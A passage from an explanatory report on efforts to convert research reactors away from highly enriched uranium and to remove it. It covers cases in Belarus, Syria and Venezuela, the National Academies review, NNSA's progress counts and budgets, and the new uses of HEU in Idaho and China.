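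Estimates of the whole stock are higher than Pomper's figure, at least partly because his covers only fresh fuel. NTI gives at least 170 kg. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Belarus suspends HEU removal talks with the United States* (2011) cites a reported figure of about 230 kg from the time of the December agreement. If that included the 85 kg already removed, about 145 kg would remain.

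Belarus was on good terms with Russia, which was receiving the fuel, but its quarrel with the United States, which was paying for the removal, was enough to stop it. Fifteen years later, Lukashenko still seems to see the uranium as leverage. In September 2026 he offered to cooperate with Washington on nuclear security, which the Belarusian news site Pozirk discussed in *Łukašenka's bargaining chips for Washington* (2026).

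### The Chinese miniature reactors

The five miniature reactors that China exported hold only about 1 kg of HEU each. Pakistan's reactor has 344 thin fuel pins, each containing about 2.9 grams of uranium-235 (Mahmood 2008, *Conversion of MNSR (PARR-2) from HEU to LEU Fuel*).

Mahmood calculated that uranium oxide enriched to 12.3–12.6% could replace the HEU. The neutron flux at the sample positions would fall by about 8% at the usual 30 kilowatts, but raising the power to 33 kilowatts would restore it. The design looked workable, but Pakistan has not announced a conversion.

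Ghana was the first country to return HEU fuel from a Chinese-designed reactor to China. Work on converting these reactors began in 2006, and operators removed Ghana's HEU core in August 2016 and finished installing the new one in July 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Ghanaian research reactor now set to run on LEU*. The old core went back to China in 2017. Nigeria followed in 2018, using what engineers had learned in Ghana.

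Iran, Pakistan and Syria still have their HEU cores, but Syria has begun to plan a replacement. Its officials discussed the change with American, Canadian and other specialists during a week of talks in Vienna, according to the state news agency report *Syria discusses low-enriched fuel for MNSR reactor at IAEA talks in Vienna* (Alzuhairi, 2026). The talks ended on 4 June 2026, 18 months after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad.

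They produced no public date. On 21 June the Syrian Atomic Energy Commission denied rumours that it was giving the reactor away and said it would replace the fuel at the end of the current core's life. Dhawa (2026), in *Syrian Atomic Energy Commission denies reports on transfer of research reactor*, quotes the commission's spokesman as saying that foreign help had nothing to do with sovereignty or ownership. The commission plainly expected the kind of suspicion that had stopped the removal in Pakistan.

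In August Syria's foreign minister said nuclear material found at an undisclosed site would stay in the country under IAEA safeguards (Reuters, *Nuclear material found in Syria will remain in the country, minister says*, 2026). This was a separate discovery and does not appear to affect the plan for the reactor.

### Venezuela, 2026: six weeks after 35 years

Venezuela's RV-1 reactor, near Caracas, stopped operating in 1991. The United States took back 56 spent assemblies of American origin in 1998 and 1999, but Britain had supplied the rest (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *HEU removed from Venezuela*, 2026). Neither the American nor the Russian take-back programme covered British uranium, so 20 British assemblies stayed in the country. Two American fuel plates and six small samples also remained.

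In January 2026 the Trump administration removed and arrested President Nicolás Maduro. Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Venezuela in February and discussed the fuel. A team from Savannah River inspected the site in March, and less than six weeks later the uranium was out of the reactor. The Venezuelan military guarded the convoy that took the uranium about 160 km by night to Puerto Cabello, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela* and the Washington Examiner's *US removes highly enriched uranium from Venezuelan research reactor*. A British ship carried the cask to Charleston, and NNSA announced its arrival on 8 May.

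NNSA credited President Donald Trump's leadership for completing the operation in months when it would normally take years. The change of government clearly made the operation possible, but it also helped that all the fuel fit into one cask, the reactor had been idle for decades, and the port was close. Savannah River also already had a place to store the fuel, though its staff had to retrain operators and prepare equipment at short notice, according to Savannah River Site's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission*.

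The security gain was small. The 13.5 kg of uranium was enriched to just above 20%, so it contained about 2.7 kg of uranium-235, roughly a ninth of a significant quantity. If the enrichment had been slightly lower, the uranium would have been LEU and shipping it out would not have counted as a removal of HEU.

### Why some removals stall

| Removal | HEU | Time taken | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
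| Vinča, fresh fuel, 2002 | 48.4 kg | 14 months from approval | Milošević's government, Russian law |
| Romania, spent fuel, 2009 | 23.7 kg | Over 3 years from choice of cask | New type of licence |
| Libya, spent fuel, 2009 | 5.2 kg | One month late | Dispute with Washington |
| Vinča, spent fuel, 2010 | 13.1 kg when new | 8 years after the fresh fuel | Poor condition, cost |
| Ghana, reactor core, 2017 | About 1 kg | 11 years from start of project | New fuel, complex logistics |
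| Venezuela, spent fuel, 2026 | 13.5 kg | Under 6 weeks from first site visit | No earlier deal for British fuel |
| Belarus, fresh fuel | Nearly 100 kg | Suspended in 2011 | American sanctions |

Politics had the most influence on when a removal could start. Vinča's fresh fuel and Venezuela's spent fuel had sat unused for decades, and both left within two years of a change of government. The removals from Romania and Ghana did not depend on a change of government, and their delays were technical. Even with a cooperative government, a removal can wait years for a licence or a new fuel.

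Political delays are also harder to predict. Libya stopped its shipment when everything was ready, and Belarus stopped after returning part of its stock. Both could do so because American officials had shown how much they wanted the uranium. Libya turned out to want little more than a telephone call, while Belarus wanted an end to sanctions imposed over its human rights record. American officials insisted on keeping the sanctions separate from the uranium. Giving in would have encouraged other owners to make similar demands.

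The cost of recovering fuel depends largely on whether it has been irradiated. At Vinča, the State Department paid about $42,000 per kilogram to acquire, move and dilute the fresh HEU. The contract for the spent fuel works out at $1.9 million per kilogram of HEU. That contract also covered 2.4 tonnes of LEU, so the figure exaggerates the difference, but Iraq's irradiated fuel cost roughly $1 million a kilogram. The 1996 American programme expected to spend $1 billion on fuel containing about 5 tonnes of HEU, or $200,000 a kilogram. It could spread the cost of ships, storage and staff over many deliveries.

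Owners may also want something in return for fuel that still has value. Since Vinča, the United States has found a less awkward way to pay them than buying HEU. *Foreign Research Reactor Uranium Supply Program* (Nelson and Eddy, 2010) explains that NNSA often offers credit towards new LEU, based on the net value of the returned uranium. This works well for a reactor that will keep running, but the credit is no use for a closed one like RV-1.

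Laws in the receiving country can delay a removal even when the owner is willing. Russia had no law for accepting Vinča's fuel in the 1990s, and problems with environmental approvals then delayed spent fuel from other countries. The American offer had lapsed for similar reasons. These obstacles affect every owner at once, so resolving them can achieve more than any single negotiation.

### What happens after arrival

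Landers and colleagues report that Mayak may store spent fuel for up to 20 years before reprocessing it. Some of the HEU fuel that Romania, Libya and Serbia sent in 2009 and 2010 could therefore still be there. After reprocessing, the uranium becomes fuel for power stations, and the remaining waste goes into glass for eventual burial.

The United States originally expected to bury much of the fuel it took back. In 1996 the Department of Energy planned to develop ways of packaging the spent fuel for a geological repository and to reprocess any that became unsafe to store. The shortage of HALEU has since made the uranium more attractive. Venezuela's fuel is now in storage at Savannah River and will later go to H Canyon, the only large shielded plant of its kind operating in the country. Technicians there will recover the uranium and turn it into HALEU for new types of power reactor.

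Mixing a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, enriched to 93%, with about 3.8 kg of natural uranium makes almost 5 kg at 19.75%. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee melt the two together in a vacuum furnace, cast the mixture into hollow cylinders and break these into pieces for fuel manufacturers.

Uranium from spent fuel is less convenient because some of its uranium-235 has absorbed neutrons without splitting and become uranium-236, which chemical processing cannot remove. Nelson and Eddy write that some manufacturers and reactor operators reject reprocessed uranium for this reason, and Y-12 makes its research reactor fuel from cleaner military HEU instead. Power reactor companies may be more willing to accept it, since they have few other sources.

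The 13.5 kg of uranium from Venezuela is enriched to just above 20%, so it needs hardly any dilution and will yield about 14 kg of HALEU at most, a small fraction of one power reactor's core.

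## Audits and counts: how far the effort has come

NNSA runs the American conversion and removal programmes and also keeps the official count of their progress. Outside reviewers have checked parts of it. GAO audited the records of exported HEU and the security of foreign sites, and the Department of Energy's inspector general examined how much spent fuel was coming back. The National Academies produced the broadest review in 2016. Congress had ordered it in the 2012 law on medical isotopes that also led to the NRC's count of exports.

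### The 2016 study

The Academies' committee first had to establish which reactors still used HEU, because the existing lists differed. It compared those from the American conversion office, the IAEA, NTI and others. In July 2015 it held a meeting in Vienna where IAEA staff and reactor specialists from around the world agreed on a joint list. The committee then added a critical assembly in Belarus and France's unfinished Jules Horowitz reactor, which was expected to need HEU for full operation.

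The final list has 74 civilian reactors in 18 countries, including 32 in Russia, eight in the United States, six in France, and four each in China and Japan. Critical assemblies and similar mock-up cores make up 29 of the 74. The list does not include reactors with defence missions because Congress asked only about civilian ones, though the National Academies note that some reactors move between the two categories.

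A few reactors use most of the fuel. The committee estimated that seven of the 74 accounted for 80% of annual consumption:

| Reactor | Country | HEU per year |
|---|---|---|
| ATR | United States | 120 kg |
| HFIR | United States | 80 kg |
| MIR.M1 | Russia | 62 kg |
| Grenoble high-flux reactor | France | 55 kg |
| FRM-II | Germany | 38 kg |
| BR2 | Belgium | 29 kg |
| University of Missouri | United States | 24 kg |

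These add up to 408 kg, which implies a world total of about 510 kg a year. The estimates are rough; Grenoble's four cycles a year, for example, need only about 40 kg. But six of the seven reactors were still running on HEU in 2026, so the conversions completed since the study have not included most of the largest users.

The committee's most contested idea was the interim step to silicide fuel enriched to 45% or less. The committee also wanted the United States to dilute the 20 tonnes of HEU then set aside for research reactors to whatever level a quick study found workable. European operators had calculated whether their reactors could use such fuel, but American operators had not.

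No operator took the interim step, which would have required two fuel changes and two safety reviews instead of one of each. The committee estimated that LEU was 15–20 years away, and ten years later none of the high-performance reactors has converted. The extra work would have been a reasonable objection if the wait were only a few years. The committee's estimate of the savings works out at about 180 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, so if the reactors had switched by 2021, they would have saved roughly 900 kg by now.

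The committee also asked the White House science office for a 50-year plan to meet the country's need for neutrons. The American high-performance reactors would be 65 years old on average by about 2030, when their owners expected to convert them and renew their licences. Different agencies ran them, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether new reactors would be a better use of the money.

### Slipping deadlines

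The committee went through a decade of NNSA's budget requests to see when the agency expected to finish. The first three columns below come from those requests.

| Announced in | Reactors to convert or close | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Not given | 2013 | Missed |
| 2005–2006 | 105–106 | 2014 | Missed, with just over 90 done by early 2016 |
| 2007–2009 | 129 | 2018 | Missed |
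| 2010–2011 | 200 | 2020 | Missed, with just over 100 done by 2021 |
| 2012 | 200 | 2025 | Missed, with 111 done |
| 2013 | 200 | 2030 | Very unlikely |
| 2014 | 200 | 2035 | Open |

The figure for early 2016 comes from Dalton (2016), *HEU 'Minimisation Programme' Is Needed On Worldwide Scale, Says Report*. The 200 must include many reactors that had already converted or closed, since the committee found only 74 civilian reactors still using HEU.

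The target date slipped by 22 years between 2004 and 2014. NNSA could attribute part of the delay to added work, because after 2004 it took on reactors that neither the United States nor Russia had designed, and later many critical assemblies. But the largest expansion, from 129 reactors to 200, added only two years. The target slipped another 15 years between 2011 and 2014, while the number of reactors stayed the same. Most of the delay therefore came from work that was harder than planned, above all on the dense fuels.

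The programme also cannot finish by 2035 without Russia, which had more than 40% of the reactors on the committee's list. Most of the Russian reactors could convert with fuel that already existed or soon would. The United States had been paying for the conversion work, but the two governments ended the arrangement shortly before the study came out. The committee found that conversion was not a high priority for Russia and that outsiders had little influence over it.

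### What counts as converted

According to IAEA figures reported by World Nuclear News, 111 research reactors and isotope plants had converted or closed by 2026, and more than 6,930 kg of HEU had been returned to its country of origin or otherwise disposed of. NNSA's total is also 111. NNSA described the Kyoto assembly in December 2025 as the 111th reactor, but the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* also counts isotope production facilities in the 111.

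The total includes both conversions and permanent shutdowns. The American Nuclear Society's *The ongoing effort to convert the world’s research reactors* gives an earlier breakdown of 71 conversions and 31 shutdowns. Closing a reactor ends its demand for HEU, as converting it does, but doesn't show that LEU can do the same work. Many of the reactors that shut down were also old enough that they might have closed anyway.

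The National Academies made the more serious complaint that NNSA counted a reactor as "converted" as soon as it had received one LEU fuel element. Where operators replace elements one at a time, HEU can stay in the core for years afterwards, and spent HEU can stay in the storage pond even longer. NNSA counted the Kyoto assembly as converted before the Japanese regulator had allowed it to restart.

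The committee therefore asked NNSA to report five things separately:

- conversions in progress;
- conversions completed, with all HEU gone from the site;
- shutdowns;
- the reduction in HEU stored at reactor sites; and
- the reduction in weapon-grade fuel shipped to reactors.

The 2027 budget request still combines conversions and shutdowns in one number, so converting ATR would count the same as closing a reactor that had not needed new fuel for 30 years.

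### Kilograms and countries

Weight is a better measure of risk than the number of reactors, but the weight totals also differ in what they include. NNSA's figure of 7,350 kg is about 420 kg above the IAEA's, probably because NNSA includes plutonium. Belgium, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Switzerland and Japan have all sent plutonium to the United States, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM, 2026).

 

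World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* gives a much lower figure of almost 3,500 kg, which covers only removals that the IAEA had supported.

Pomper and colleagues obtained a breakdown from NNSA in March 2021. Of the 6,810.6 kg of HEU removed or diluted by then, 1,633.5 kg was of American origin, 2,282.3 kg was Russian, and 2,894.8 kg was "gap" material that neither take-back programme covered. Gap material is the largest category but gets the least attention. It probably includes the nearly 700 kg that Britain sent to the United States in 2016, a record for one country. Britain has nuclear weapons and guards its own HEU, so that transfer probably reduced the risk of theft by less than one would expect from its weight.

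Removals have slowed sharply. The total rose by about 400 kg a year between 2010 and 2021. If the 2021 figure covers only HEU, as Pomper and colleagues describe it, the IAEA's latest total is about 120 kg higher, which works out to about 25 kg a year. Some slowdown was inevitable once the stocks that were easier to remove had gone. NNSA's target for 2027 is 15 kg.

Counts of countries vary too. NTI reports that 25 countries have given up all their HEU or separated plutonium over the past two decades and that 24 still have weapons-usable material. Pomper and colleagues count 33 countries and Taiwan as cleared of HEU by 2021, but over a longer period. In a 2018 speech, Holgate said the number of countries with HEU had fallen from 50 to 21. NTI's figure of 24 is higher, probably because it includes plutonium.

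These lists also depend on what governments have made public. Holgate named South America as one of three regions that no longer contained HEU, yet Venezuela still had 13.5 kg. NTI says Venezuela was not publicly known to have any until it shipped the material out in 2026. Venezuela was the first country in eight years to give up its last civilian HEU.

### How many reactors are left

In the latest published count, Pomper and colleagues found more than 80 reactors using HEU in 2021, over half of them in Russia. That is more than the Academies' 74, even though several reactors had converted or closed between the two counts. The newer list must therefore be broader, and it may include some of the defence reactors that the Academies left out. IPFM's *Facilities* describes an even broader count, which includes naval training reactors and fast reactors but omits closed reactors that may have HEU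 on site.

At least eight of the 74 reactors on the Academies' list have since converted or closed: two in Canada, two in Kazakhstan, one each in Ghana and Nigeria, and the Kyoto assembly, which is listed as two. Pomper and colleagues also mention about half a dozen closures since 2016, apparently in Russia. This rough update leaves about 60 civilian reactors, some 26 of them in Russia and most of the others in the United States, France, China, Belarus and Japan. The true number may be lower, because some closures get little publicity.

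The IAEA's database listed 227 operating research reactors of all kinds in June 2025, according to Christensen (2025). Roughly a quarter of them therefore still use HEU.

### Is the civilian stock worth the effort?

IPFM estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU at the start of 2025, of which about 1,100 tonnes was in weapons or available for them. Countries without nuclear weapons had about 4 tonnes, or 0.3% of the total. The best-documented thefts, at Podolsk and Sevmorput, were from a fuel factory and a naval shipyard, so a critic could argue that the money should have gone to places like those.

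The National Academies' reply, that one bomb's worth at a poorly guarded site matters more than the size of the stock, was convincing for Vinča but is less so for much of what remains, because five of the seven largest users are in countries with nuclear weapons, where a thief might have other targets. Holgate accepts part of the objection. She wants governments to give assurances that they guard military HEU at least as well as civilian HEU, and the US Navy to consider LEU for its ships.

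### Unequal rules

South Africa's complaint that countries with far more HEU are pressuring it unfairly applies to reactors as well as stocks. The United States has pressed others to convert while running its most powerful reactors on weapon-grade fuel. The National Academies warned that the lack of any American conversion since 2009 could make others doubt the US commitment, and the five US high-performance reactors still have not converted.

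Governments have never agreed on a binding rule for civilian HEU. Norway and three other countries proposed language on it at the 2005 NPT review conference, and an attempt to bring a resolution to the IAEA that year failed (Chuen and Potter, *The Oslo Symposium*, 2006). At a summit in 2016, 22 countries pledged to convert or close all their civilian HEU reactors as soon as it was technically and economically feasible. Belgium, France, Germany and Pakistan attended but did not sign, and Russia did not attend.

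Supporters can reply that the pledge applies equally to countries with and without nuclear weapons, and that owners can continue their research with LEU fuel. NTI reports that specialists now largely agree that new high-performance reactors can be designed to use LEU. These points answer the complaint about reactors better than the complaint about stocks, because a country with nuclear weapons still has plenty of HEU after it converts its reactors. That inequality is real, but it does not make HEU in a country without nuclear weapons any harder to steal. The most useful answer would be for the United States and France to convert their own reactors.

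### Guards instead of new fuel

Better security can start working within months, whereas the dense fuels have taken decades to develop. Guards also protect against sabotage, which conversion does little to prevent. A converted reactor still needs guards until its old fuel has been removed.

The National Academies call security "by definition impermanent and potentially imperfect" and prefer elimination, which they describe as more effective once complete. Guarding the material also costs money every year. If properly guarding Vinča's spent fuel had cost $1 million a year, an invented but plausible figure, the $25 million removal contract would have paid for itself in 25 years, and the uranium would have stayed dangerous for far longer.

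War is a stronger reason to prefer removal, because no guard force can be relied on when a site is caught in fighting. Ukraine gave up its last HEU in 2012, after nearly two decades of American pressure. NTI points out that sites with weapons-usable material could otherwise have been caught in the fighting with Russia.

Better security may be the only option for now at Russia's critical assemblies, since the United States no longer has a conversion programme in Russia. The uranium can be removed only if its owner agrees to give it up; otherwise it has to be guarded where it is.

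### Budget pressure

The administration's 2027 request would cut funding for NNSA's conversion and removal office by 19%, but the overall cut comes from plutonium work, much of which would move to the weapons programme. Funding for conversion and uranium supply would fall by 18%, from $143 million to $118 million, while funding for removals would rise by 83%, from $38 million to $69 million. Together they would get about 3% more than in 2026.

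NNSA says the conversion budget is lower because Congress gave the high-performance reactors extra money in 2026 that will last through 2027. Part of the conversion budget pays for recovering HALEU for power reactor companies, so less than $118 million would go to conversion itself. The increase for removals would pay for equipment to collect spent fuel at short notice and for a mobile system to dilute the remaining HEU in Norway, which has hosted the main international meetings on reducing HEU use since 2006.

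The request would make a larger cut, 29%, to international nuclear security, again partly because 2026 funding included extra money. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that both armed services committees backed the requested total for nonproliferation. By mid-July the Senate had not produced its spending bill.

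### An American experiment with 600 kg of HEU

The Department of Energy is preparing a new civilian reactor that would use weapon-grade uranium. The Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment in Idaho would dissolve its fuel in liquid salt and run for six months at 200 kilowatts, according to Physics Today's *DOE plans bomb grade uranium fuel for Idaho reactor*. It would need more than 600 kg of HEU. By the Academies' estimates, all the world's research reactors together use less than that in a year.

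The experiment is meant to support a commercial reactor that would use HALEU. IPFM's *US reactor experiment to use HEU* (2023) reports that the department chose HEU for the experiment to save money. The uranium would come from an existing stock at the Idaho laboratory, and the government would still own it.

In May 2023 a group of former officials and other specialists asked the department to suspend the project until it had an LEU design. Their letter, *Proposed MCRE Reactor Violates U.S. Nonproliferation Policy of HEU Minimization* (2023), said the fuel would be enough for dozens of nuclear weapons. The fuel amounts to about 22 significant quantities as the IAEA defines them. An article in Scientific American argued that other countries would reject a double standard and insist on using HEU too.

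The direct risk of theft seems small, since the uranium is already in Idaho and would stay there. The damage to American credibility is harder to judge. A country that wants to keep its HEU could now point out that the United States chose HEU for a new reactor because it was cheaper. American law does not accept that kind of reason from foreign buyers when an LEU fuel is available.

In October 2026 the department approved money for an accelerated final stage of the project, and the reactor is due to start in 2027 (World Nuclear News, *US DOE funding to accelerate molten salt reactor development*, 2026). No switch to LEU appears to have been announced.

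### Russian fuel for China's breeder reactors

Russia is exporting HEU on a larger scale for power reactors. China has built two CFR-600 reactors on its south-eastern coast. These are breeder reactors, designed to produce plutonium as they run. Zhang (2026), in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*, reports that Russia supplied HEU for the first reactor's initial core under a contract covering seven years of operation.

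The second reactor probably began trial operation in autumn 2026. An industry source told Zhang that it also uses Russian HEU, but no delivery has been made public. Thermal satellite images of the site are consistent with the reactor running, but they cannot show which of the two units is on because both share a cooling-water outlet.

Russia and China already have nuclear weapons, and the terms of the Russian supply bar China from using the plutonium for military purposes. The trade therefore adds less proliferation risk than a sale to a country without nuclear weapons would. But it gives Russia a commercial reason to keep producing HEU. In 2018, Holgate urged Russia to stop producing it for export. China may later switch to its own fuel. It has completed a production line for what it calls medium-enriched uranium and a plant for fuel that contains plutonium, which can also be used in weapons.
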